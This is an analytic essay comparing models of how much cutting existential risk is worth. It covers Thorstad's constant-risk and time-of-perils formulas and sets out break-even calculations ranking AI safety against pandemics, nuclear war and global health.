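Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), calculates what a reduction is worth if the danger never goes away. In an earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he credits the basic model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has a value v, each brings the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then:

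v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1% per century.

If humanity survives the present century, it gains v and then has the same prospects as before. Surviving is therefore worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The value of a cut in this century's risk is the number of percentage points removed, written as a probability, multiplied by v/r:

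- A proportional cut f removes f × r, so it is worth f × r × v/r = fv.
- An absolute cut d is worth d × v/r = dv/r.

The first result does not depend on the baseline risk. Removing 10% of a 20% risk saves ten times as many percentage points as removing 10% of a 2% risk, but the future it protects is expected to be only a tenth as long. Even eliminating this century's risk completely is worth no more than v.

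Under absolute reduction, reducing risk is less valuable when the baseline risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% per century and 0.05v when it is 2%.

The next table compares these results with those for a one-off risk, which humanity faces only in this century. Surviving it is worth 1,000v, however large the risk was.

| Cut in this century's risk | Same risk every century | One-off risk |
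|---|---|---|
| 10% of a 2% risk | 0.1v | 2v |
| 10% of a 20% risk | 0.1v | 20v |
| 0.1 points off a 2% risk | 0.05v | 1v |
| 0.1 points off a 20% risk | 0.005v | 1v |

According to one reader, Ord says in an appendix to *The Precipice* that either a high or a low risk today could make the stronger case for action. A low risk makes it harder to remove a given number of percentage points, but it also suggests humanity is more likely to survive later dangers. If the risk stays constant over time and action reduces it proportionally, the two effects cancel exactly.

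The two effects of r cancel only because the model uses the same r for this century and every later one. Suppose two people agree that the risk will be 1% in each later century, so surviving this one is worth 100v to both. One estimates this century's risk at 10% and the other at 50%. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.1v to each of them. A proportional cut of 10% is worth 1v to the first person and 5v to the second, so its value rises in proportion to this century's risk, as it would for a one-off risk.

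Thorstad's result therefore applies to a disagreement about AI only if the person with the higher estimate of risk this century also has a higher estimate for later centuries. Someone who is worried because technology keeps giving people new means of destruction may well have both, but someone who expects one dangerous transition to superhuman AI need not.

### Larger futures and longer-lasting cuts

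Later centuries could have more people with better lives, so a constant value per century may seem too pessimistic. Thorstad therefore also models value that grows over time. If it grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, a proportional cut is worth fv/r. If it grows with the square of time, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r².

Growth makes every cut in risk more valuable, especially when the estimated risk is low. Under linear growth, a 10% proportional cut is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% per century and 50v at 0.2%. Under quadratic growth, the figures are 4.5v and about 50,000v. A proportional cut is therefore no longer worth the same at every baseline risk, and optimists should value it more than pessimists should.

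Reducing the risk by a fraction f in every century is worth v/r × f/(1 − f), where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century before the reduction. If r is 20%, permanently removing a tenth of the risk is worth only five-ninths of the value of one century.

A reader of the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected that humanity could eventually make each century a billion times as valuable as the present one. If that happened from the next century onwards, even with a constant baseline risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, would be worth about 80 million times the value of the present century. The benefit therefore needn't be modest, but this doesn't make pessimism an argument for safety work, because the value of the cut is roughly proportional to 1 − r, where r is the baseline risk per century. That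 value is nearly the same at any low level of risk and is smaller when the risk is high.

### One danger among several

In the constant-risk model, a project that reduces only one kind of danger leaves the others in place in every century. If b is the part of the total risk r that the project addresses, reducing that part by a fraction f for one century is worth f × b × v/r.

Thorstad uses this formula to revise a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the extinction risk from biology. In one of their cases, that risk is 1 in 20,000 per century, and each year of life saved costs $50. Their calculation assumes that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If humanity faces a total risk of 20% per century, and the spending reduces risk only in this century, the cost rises to $100,000 per year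 of life. At a total risk of 1% per century, it is $5,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

The same formula shows how a recurring AI risk would combine with other dangers. The next table assumes that the other dangers total 5% per century and that AI adds a risk, which never falls, to each century.

| AI risk per century | Value of removing 10% of it this century | Value of removing 0.1 points this century |
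|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002v | 0.020v |
| 1% | 0.017v | 0.017v |
| 10% | 0.067v | 0.007v |
| 50% | 0.091v | 0.002v |

Under proportional reduction, a higher estimate of AI risk now makes the work more valuable, but much less than in a one-off model. Raising the estimate from 0.1% to 50% multiplies the risk by 500 but the value of the work by only about 46. This is because a higher estimate also shortens the expected future, which offsets very little of the increase in value when AI is a small part of the total risk and nearly all of it when AI is most of the total. Under absolute reduction, the value falls as the estimate rises, by a factor of about 11 from the top of the table to the bottom.

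### A small cut that requires a large change

Thorstad has another complaint about Bostrom's claim that a cut of one millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. The claim concerns *cumulative* risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point over a very long period. If the risk in each century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is:

1 − (1 − r)^N

Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must be no more than about 1.8 in a million per century. Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, but his formula gives about 1.8. If the risk is 20% per century, the chance of lasting a billion years has more than 900,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

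Someone who believes in a constant 20% risk would therefore have to cut it about 100,000-fold, or by more than 99.999%, in every century to achieve Bostrom's reduction of one millionth of a percentage point. If only this century's risk falls by that amount, the formula dv/r gives a value of 50 lives instead of a hundred million.

Thorstad concludes that estimates should use the risk per century, because people today can influence the dangers of nearby centuries far more easily than those of the distant future. An absolute figure is ambiguous if it doesn't state its period, since a cut of 0.01 percentage points could mean a modest success against this century's risk or an enormous success against all future risk.

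How large the reduction must be depends on how the risk changes over time. One reader preferred a two-stage model, with a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and then a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting a billion years. In this model, raising the chance of surviving the first stage from 1% to 1.01% is enough to add 1 in 100 million to the chance of lasting a billion years. The cumulative and near-term reductions still differ, but the model doesn't require making every later century 100,000 times safer.

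### A dangerous period followed by a safer one

Many people who think existential risk is high expect it to fall if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes Ord's version, in which he discounts the future only for the chance of catastrophe. Ord thinks this chance varies over time and is unusually high now.

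Later dangers reduce the value of cutting risk today, and Ord's estimates suggest by how much. He puts existential risk at one in six over the next hundred years and about one in two over humanity's whole future. These figures imply that if humanity survives this century, it has a 60% chance of surviving all later dangers. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point therefore raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.6 points.

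Thorstad extends his model to this case. Suppose the danger lasts for N centuries, including this one, with a risk of r in each, and that the future afterwards is worth F. A proportional cut f in this century's risk is then worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × F

The first term is the benefit during the dangerous centuries and is at most v. The second is usually far larger. It is the product of the points removed, the chance of surviving the remaining N − 1 dangerous centuries, and the value of reaching safety.

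The table shows the value of a 10% proportional cut if the later risk is 0.1% per century, which makes F 999v. The 16v and 2.8v in the 20% row are Thorstad's, and the other values follow from his formulas.

| Risk per dangerous century | One dangerous century | Two | Ten | Danger never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0v | 1.0v | 0.9v | 0.1v |
| 10% | 10v | 9.0v | 3.9v | 0.1v |
| 20% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
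| 50% | 50v | 25v | 0.2v | 0.1v |
| 90% | 90v | 9.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

With one dangerous century, the value of a proportional cut rises in proportion to the risk. With more than one, the value rises and then falls, and its large second term peaks when r = 1/N, where r is the risk in each dangerous century and N is the number of such centuries. A pessimist who expects two dangerous centuries should value a proportional cut more than an optimist does until the risk reaches about 50%. With ten, the turning point is about 10%, because at higher levels of risk humanity is unlikely to reach safety even if it survives this century.

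An absolute cut has the same value at every baseline risk only when there is one dangerous century. With ten dangerous centuries, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth about 0.9v if the risk is 1% per century, 0.4v if it is 10% and 0.1v if it is 20%. Thorstad's claim that pessimism lowers the value of an absolute cut therefore holds whenever the danger lasts beyond this century, though the effect is small if the danger ends soon.

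In reply to Thorstad, a commenter applied this kind of model to Bostrom's scenario, with a risk of 10% in each of ten centuries and one in a million per century afterwards. The future is then worth about 3.5 × 10^14 lives. The commenter considered a proportional cut of 1 in 100 million in this century's risk, which lowers the absolute risk by one in a billion. With the commenter's inputs, this saves about 390,000 expected lives, although the comment gives 1.4 million. If the risk stayed at 10% forever, the same cut would save ten expected lives.

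The commenter gave the model only a 5% chance of being right, but multiplying by that chance still leaves about 19,000 lives. Doubt about whether the danger will end therefore reduces the value of the work roughly in proportion to the doubt, and the possibility of a safe future dominates the calculation unless someone thinks it extremely unlikely.

### Will the danger end?

Thorstad thinks that people who put the present risk very high have given weak reasons to expect it to fall so far. They usually blame new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. He considers three ways in which the danger might end:

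- Humanity might become wiser or more united. But China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of theirs does.
- Richer societies might spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in an economic model, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most pessimists blame technology, and that it assumes societies will spend the right amount.
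- People might settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at only about 1 in 10,000 this century. A hostile superintelligent AI could probably reach a colony on Mars.

The reader who thought later centuries could be far more valuable also objected that engineers routinely cut failure rates by huge factors when they develop aircraft and computers. A civilisation trying to survive might do the same. However, engineers learn from crashes, and nobody could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

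Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for instance by giving control of civilisation to a single entity that can manage every other risk. This omission matters most when valuing AI safety work. If advanced AI will either destroy humanity or make it much safer, the AI risk is close to a one-off risk, and a higher estimate of that risk makes a given proportional cut more valuable. If humanity could survive the arrival of advanced AI and remain exposed to equally dangerous technologies, the constant-risk model fits better.

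Uncertainty about a constant risk also affects the two kinds of reduction differently. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on a Rethink Priorities report, a reader suggests treating the risk per century as unknown and updating the estimate as humanity survives. The longer humanity lasts, the more likely it is that the risk was always low, so the estimated risk falls even though the true risk stays constant.

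Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20% in every century. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.1v if the risk is 1% and 0.005v if it is 20%, or about 0.053v on average. That is more than five times its value at a known risk of 10.5%, the average of the two risks. A proportional cut of 10% is worth 0.1v at either risk, so uncertainty about the risk does not increase its value. For the same reason, a lower estimate of the risk does not make safety work more valuable if the work reduces risk proportionally.

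### More varied paths

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, the report by Muñoz Morán that prompted this comment, tests a wider range of futures. It divides time into years instead of centuries and combines four paths for the risk with five for the value of the future. The reduction in risk can also last any number of years.

In one of the report's examples, the risk is 20% over the first hundred years and 0.01% a year after that. Over a horizon of 10,000 years, halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of the world as it is now. If the first century's annual risk continued forever, the constant-risk formula would give 2.5 years.

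The next table shows the value of removing 0.01% of the risk for five years, again measured in years of the present world. "Cubic growth" means that value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space in all directions.

| Path of the risk | Constant value | Cubic growth | Growth up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One dangerous period | 0.0089 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
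| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 203 |

The top-left figure is almost exactly 5 × 0.01% of a year, which matches Thorstad's result fv. Replacing constant risk with one dangerous period makes the reduction about 18 times as valuable if the value of each year stays the same, and about 160,000 times as valuable under cubic growth. A second dangerous period removes only about a fifth of the benefit, so the case for reducing risk now doesn't depend on this being the last dangerous period. But an exponential decline in risk, at the report's default rate, makes the reduction only about 5% more valuable than under constant risk if the value of each year stays the same.

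These comparisons all assume proportional reduction. Muñoz Morán keeps that assumption because it builds in diminishing returns, which Muñoz Morán considers realistic. The table therefore can't show whether a fixed effort removes more percentage points from a higher risk, though it does show how much the future path of the risk can matter.

The value of a reduction also depends on how long it lasts. If there is one dangerous period and value stays constant, a reduction that lasts fifty years is worth ten times as much as one that lasts five, but one that lasts 500 years is worth only slightly more than twice as much as one that lasts fifty. Muñoz Morán doubts that many effects would last longer than fifty years, because political and technological changes would weaken them and someone else would probably have taken a similar step later.

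## Does AI risk still rank above other causes?

A donor choosing between causes wants to know where the next dollar removes the most risk. For each cause, that means multiplying the share of the risk removed per doubling, f, by the baseline risk, r, and dividing by the resources already going to the cause, R:

f × r / R

This is the average cut per extra dollar over the next doubling. If A stands for AI and P for engineered pandemics, the two causes rank equally when the AI baseline is:

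r_A = r_P × (f_P / f_A) × (R_A / R_P)

AI ranks first when the baseline is above this break-even point. Under this rule, reducing either risk by one percentage point is equally valuable, so both baselines must refer to outcomes that are about equally bad, such as human extinction.

### Risk and spending for the rival causes

80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites estimates ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 for the chance that a biological catastrophe causes extinction within 100 years. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

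Estimates of spending on pandemics depend on what they include. The United States is spending $27 billion on biodefence in 2026, and one estimate puts global spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks at around $130 billion a year. Most of that money would do little against a new engineered pathogen. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, weighted the spending by its relevance to the worst pandemics and got about $1 billion a year. 80,000 Hours gives $1–2 billion in its current list of problems, while its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* uses upper estimates of $10 billion for pandemics and $1 billion for AI alignment and control.

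80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next 100 years at around 0.01%; published estimates range from 0.005% to 1%. It puts relevant spending at around $1 billion a year, of which philanthropists provide about $30 million.

None of these sources estimates what doubling effort would achieve against pandemics or nuclear war. The simplest starting point is to use 5%, a figure within the published range for AI, for all three causes.

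| | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | Varies | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Relevant annual spending | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Share removed by a doubling | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Basis points removed per extra $1 billion a year | 5% of the baseline | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With these inputs, AI ranks above pandemics if its baseline is more than 0.05%, and above nuclear war if it is more than 0.01%.

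The spending figures are annual but the risks cover a century, so the comparison assumes that the extra spending lasts equally long for each cause. If nearly all the danger from AI will come in the next ten years, donors would have to fund the extra AI work for only a tenth as long as the extra pandemic work. The break-even baseline against pandemics would then fall to 0.005%.

### The ranking under each assumption

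In the next table, a doubling of AI safety work is assumed to remove 0.05 percentage points under absolute reduction, which is 5% of a 1% risk. Under the log-odds assumption, a doubling lowers the log-odds by 0.05, so all three assumptions give about the same cut at a 1% baseline. The pandemic figures stay the same because only the AI baseline changes.

| AI baseline | Proportional: AI's cut per dollar, as a multiple of the cut for pandemics | Absolute | Log-odds | Which ranks first |
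|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | AI under absolute reduction, pandemics under the other two |
| 0.3% | 6 | 20 | 6 | AI |
| 1% | 20 | 20 | 20 | AI |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 | AI |
| 50% | 1,000 | 20 | 500 | AI |
| 90% | 1,800 | 20 | 180 | AI |

If AI risk is 0.3% (the superforecasters' estimate) or higher, AI ranks first under every assumption. At 0.01%, the upper limit of Yann LeCun's estimate, it ties with nuclear war for last place under proportional reduction and the log-odds model. It still ranks first under absolute reduction, but only if doubling the field would eliminate AI risk.

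Under the absolute assumption, AI and pandemics break even at a baseline AI risk of 0.0025%. Below that, even removing all of the AI risk for $1 billion would achieve less than spending the same money on pandemics. At any baseline above 0.05%, the ranking depends only on how many percentage points safety work removes. If a doubling removed 0.0005 points, which is 5% of a 0.01% risk, pandemics would rank above AI even for someone almost certain of an AI catastrophe.

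The log-odds model has two break-even baselines, 0.05% and 99.95%. The upper one exists because safety work achieves very little when catastrophe is nearly certain. But pandemic work is then also worth very little, since humanity probably won't survive AI to benefit from it. If the risks are independent, accounting for this multiplies the value of pandemic work by 1 − r, where r is the AI baseline. The reduction in AI risk under the log-odds model already contains the same factor, so the factor cancels out of the comparison and only the lower break-even baseline remains.

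### How much the break-even baseline can move

The break-even baseline of 0.05% could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The table below varies the inputs for the rival causes and keeps AI spending at $1 billion and reduction proportional.

| Rival cause | Its baseline risk | Its annual spending | Share removed per doubling, relative to AI | Break-even AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
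| Pandemics | 0.1% | $10 billion | Equal | 0.01% |
| Pandemics | 0.1% | $2 billion | Equal | 0.05% |
| Pandemics | 0.1% | $2 billion | 5 times | 0.25% |
| Pandemics | 1% | $2 billion | Equal | 0.5% |
| Pandemics | 1% | $1 billion | 5 times | 5% |
| Nuclear war | 0.01% | $1 billion | Equal | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | $1 billion | Equal | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | $1 billion | Equal | 1% |

There are good reasons to think pandemic risk is easier to reduce. 80,000 Hours points out that public health and biosecurity are larger and better established than AI safety, and that their experts disagree much less about what would help. For example, it cites an estimate by the research group Blueprint Biosecurity that stockpiling reusable respirators for the world's essential workers would cost around $50 billion over 20 years. If the stockpile halved a 0.1% risk, and the extra AI work also lasted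 20 years, the break-even AI baseline would be about 0.4%, just above the superforecasters' estimate.

The largest uncertainty about nuclear war concerns its indirect effects. 80,000 Hours' older profile *Nuclear war* put the direct existential risk below 0.01% and the indirect risk around ten times higher. A commenter on the EA Forum post *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* also thinks most of the existential risk is indirect. A war could end international cooperation, for instance, or lead to the release of biological weapons while weakening the defences against them. Including these effects could raise the nuclear baseline to about 0.1%, which would rank nuclear war above pandemics on the inputs used here. However, 80,000 Hours warns that work on nuclear security carries a real risk of causing harm, which the calculation leaves out.

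Varying only the AI baseline can also mislead, because people who doubt that AI will cause extinction tend to doubt that pandemics will. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, published in 2023, median estimates of the chance of extinction from biological risks ranged from 0.002% to 1%. Superforecasters generally gave lower estimates than domain experts, so the low figure is probably theirs and the high figure the experts'. If so, superforecasters considered AI about 150 times as likely as pandemics to cause extinction (0.3% against 0.002%), while domain experts considered it only three times as likely (3% against 1%).

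When the risk estimates are divided by current spending, AI leads pandemics by a factor of 300 on the superforecasters' estimates and six on the domain experts'. Under proportional reduction, the superforecasters therefore have the stronger case for ranking AI first, even though they were less worried about it. However, the domain experts on AI and on pandemics may have been different people, so their two figures may not describe any one person's view.

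A little evidence also suggests that people who give a lower baseline risk expect a policy to remove a smaller share of it. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports that experts put the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5%. They expected formal reviews of the safeguards against accidental launches to cut that risk by 20%. Superforecasters gave a significantly lower baseline and expected a cut of only 10%. Under absolute reduction, the group with the lower baseline would expect the larger percentage cut. The superforecasters expected a smaller one, so the two groups' estimates of the reduction differ by more percentage points than proportional reduction would predict. This is one policy and a disaster far smaller than extinction, so it is only weak evidence about AI.

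### Does a precise estimate matter above 1%?

People who work on AI safety often call the probability of an AI catastrophe "P(doom)". The LessWrong post *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century would already make AI the most important existential risk, because pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers each seem less likely than that. Finding the exact figure between 1% and 99% would then hardly change anyone's priorities.

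The calculation supports ranking AI risk above other causes for someone who accepts the central inputs. AI risk overtakes pandemic risk at a baseline of 0.05%, and at 1% it is 20 times as large. But the post compares only the sizes of the risks. One reader replied that the most important risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, because its size must be multiplied by the change a person can make. Suppose pandemic risk is 1%, spending on it is $1 billion, and doubling that spending removes five times as large a share of the risk as doubling AI spending would. Pandemics then rank higher if the AI baseline is below 5%, so someone who puts AI risk at 2% would support pandemic work, while someone who puts it at 20% would support AI work.

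The same reader thought precision beyond an order of magnitude probably didn't matter, but pointed out that people disagree even about the order of magnitude. Some put the risk well over 1% and others closer to 0.1%, and they differ on whether a 1% risk covers the next ten years or the next eighty. The post's author agreed that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" was a better description of what doesn't matter.

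Another reader, who works on prioritisation, disagreed more strongly and said that robust, widely credible estimates would be worth more than billions of dollars of risk reduction. Such estimates affect budgets as well as rankings, and can determine whether an action, such as a company or country racing to build advanced AI first, is helpful or harmful. The author replied that a 1% chance of extinction should already make everyone very cautious.

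An example shows why 1% may not be enough. Suppose racing raises the risk of an accidental catastrophe by a tenth of its baseline, but lowers an equally serious risk from other people's use of AI by 0.5 percentage points. Racing is worthwhile if the baseline accident risk is 1%, because it adds only 0.1 points, but does more harm than good if the baseline is 20%, because it adds two points. The break-even baseline is 5%, well within the range where the post considers precision unimportant. If racing instead added a fixed number of points, the baseline would not affect the decision.

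The post is more convincing about choices within AI safety, where its question is whether people would fund any project if the risk were 90–99% but not if it were 1–10%. If every project removes a fixed share of the same risk, a higher baseline multiplies their value by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change if the risk estimate is higher because of one particular route to catastrophe, or if a project has a large downside that doesn't depend on the risk, as a long pause in AI development would.

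### Two falls of nine percentage points

In the same discussion, the author claims that reducing AI risk from 10% to 1% or from 99% to 90% would make the expected value of the future ten times higher, so the starting point doesn't matter much.

The expected value of the future depends on the chance of survival. Reducing the risk from 99% to 90% raises that chance from 1% to 10%, a factor of 10. Reducing the risk from 10% to 1% raises it from 90% to 99%, a factor of just 1.1, even though the risk falls tenfold.

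The two falls are nevertheless equally valuable if surviving is worth the same in both cases. Each adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival, and so adds 9% of the value of surviving. The tenfold increase is no larger a gain, because it starts from a future with very little expected value.

| | 10% to 1% | 99% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points removed | 9 | 9 |
| Share of the risk removed | 90% | about 9% |
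| Increase in the chance of survival | 1.1-fold | 10-fold |
| Fall in the odds of catastrophe | 11-fold | 11-fold |

The last row shows that the two falls are also equal in log-odds. If safety work lowers the log-odds in equal steps, the same effort could achieve either fall. But the starting point still matters, because an 11-fold fall in the odds from a baseline of 50% would cut the risk by nearly 42 percentage points, to about 8%.

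### Where 80,000 Hours ranks AI

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. In June 2025, it added a separate entry near the top of its list for people using AI to seize power, and included nuclear weapons under great power conflict (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). A copy of the list that Small Wars Journal reposted in January 2026 puts power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. 80,000 Hours' career guide describes these three as "nearly tied".

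80,000 Hours gives several reasons for putting AI at the top. Advanced AI might be the most consequential development in history, its dangers could include extinction and might arrive soon, and fewer than 10,000 people are working to reduce them. AI is also likely to affect every other problem on the list. The organisation names four assumptions as probably the most important and controversial:

- AI with broadly human-level abilities could arrive very soon and transform the world.
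- Existential and catastrophic risks deserve priority because of their extreme scale.
- All future generations matter.
- People should be willing to work on problems where it is very uncertain what would help.

None of these four claims is a figure for the baseline risk or for the share of it that more work would remove. If all four were wrong, 80,000 Hours thinks factory farming and global health would become relatively higher priorities. 80,000 Hours also thinks that if advanced AI is as close as it fears, AI and pandemics could plausibly stay at the top even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

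The near tie is hard to reproduce with proportional reduction. At a baseline of 10%, about what 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022, AI leads pandemics by a factor of 200 on the central inputs. Cancelling that lead requires raising pandemic risk to 1%, lowering the relevant spending to $1 billion, and assuming that a doubling removes half of the risk from pandemics but only 5% of the risk from AI. Under absolute reduction, with 0.05 points removed per doubling, the first two changes alone are enough.

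80,000 Hours also discounts large differences between its scores. The scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times as pressing as others, but it believes the true differences are smaller, partly because an extreme score may be a mistake.

The organisation's threshold for confidence in a ranking is a gap of four points, or a factor of 100. On the central inputs, this is much harder to meet than the break-even baseline. Under proportional reduction, AI leads pandemics by four points only if its baseline is at least 5%. In the log-odds model, the baseline must be between about 5% and 95%. Under absolute reduction, AI's lead stays at 2.6 points for every baseline from 0.05% upwards, which is below the threshold, so the ranking is always closer to a toss-up.

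Under proportional reduction, a hundredfold disagreement about AI risk can therefore determine whether AI's lead over pandemics is large enough to justify confidence in the ranking. Someone who puts the risk at 10% gives AI a lead of 4.6 points, which is large enough. Someone who puts it at 0.1% also ranks AI first, but by only 0.6 points, which is too small.

### What a percentage point is worth

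We can compare AI safety with work on pandemics without deciding how much a percentage point of extinction risk is worth, because the same value appears on both sides and cancels. Comparing it with global health requires that value, and the three assumptions don't provide it. We can use them to predict how many points safety work removes, but not to convert those points into lives saved.

80,000 Hours estimates a minimum value for reducing extinction risk by counting only people alive today. It says that a 1% cut in the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people does as much good as saving 80 million of them. This is correct if the cut is one percentage point, but a proportional cut of 1% from a 10% risk would save only 8 million in expectation.

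By the same calculation, reducing the risk by one basis point is worth 800,000 lives. The EA Forum post *cost effective pandemic preparedness* cites GiveWell's estimate that global health programmes can save a life for around $5,000, so saving 800,000 lives through them would cost $4 billion. If the extra $1 billion a year for AI safety has to continue for ten years, it will cost $10 billion in total and must reduce the risk by at least 2.5 basis points to do as much good as the same money spent on global health.

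| Assumption | AI baseline needed to match global health, counting only people alive today |
|---|---|
| Proportional (5% removed) | 0.5% |
| Absolute (0.05 points removed) | 0.025% |
| Log-odds (a step of 0.05) | About 0.5% |

The superforecasters' 0.3% puts AI above pandemics on the central inputs, but not above global health unless safety work removes a fixed number of percentage points. The 0.5% risk needed to match global health depends on other choices. At $3,000 per life, the career guide's figure, it would rise to about 0.8%. If future generations made ten times as many lives depend on avoiding extinction, it would fall to 0.05%, which would reverse the ranking. The number of years of spending matters here because it no longer cancels. A single year of extra spending with the same effect would also lower the threshold to 0.05%.

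80,000 Hours has lowered its estimate of AI's advantage over global health. Its 2016 scores made AI over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*. Its current guide says work on AI is plausibly 100 times as impactful as work on global health, because AI risks receive less than 1% as much investment and are existential in scale. With the inputs above, and counting only present lives, a factor of 100 would require a baseline risk of 50% under proportional reduction. Under absolute reduction, work on AI would have only twice the impact of work on global health at any baseline, so a factor of 100 would require a higher value per percentage point or much more effective safety work.

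Pandemic work also saves lives in disasters that would never threaten extinction. *Cost effective pandemic preparedness* estimates that preventing all pandemic deaths would be at least as cost-effective as global health work if it cost no more than $8 billion a year. By that standard, preventing 5% of those deaths would be worth $400 million a year, a fifth of the $2 billion that a doubling costs in the central case. According to the post, some opportunities would probably do much better, including a programme to develop vaccines and treatments within 100 days of an outbreak. These benefits don't depend on any estimate of extinction risk, so they matter relatively more to someone who thinks extinction is unlikely.
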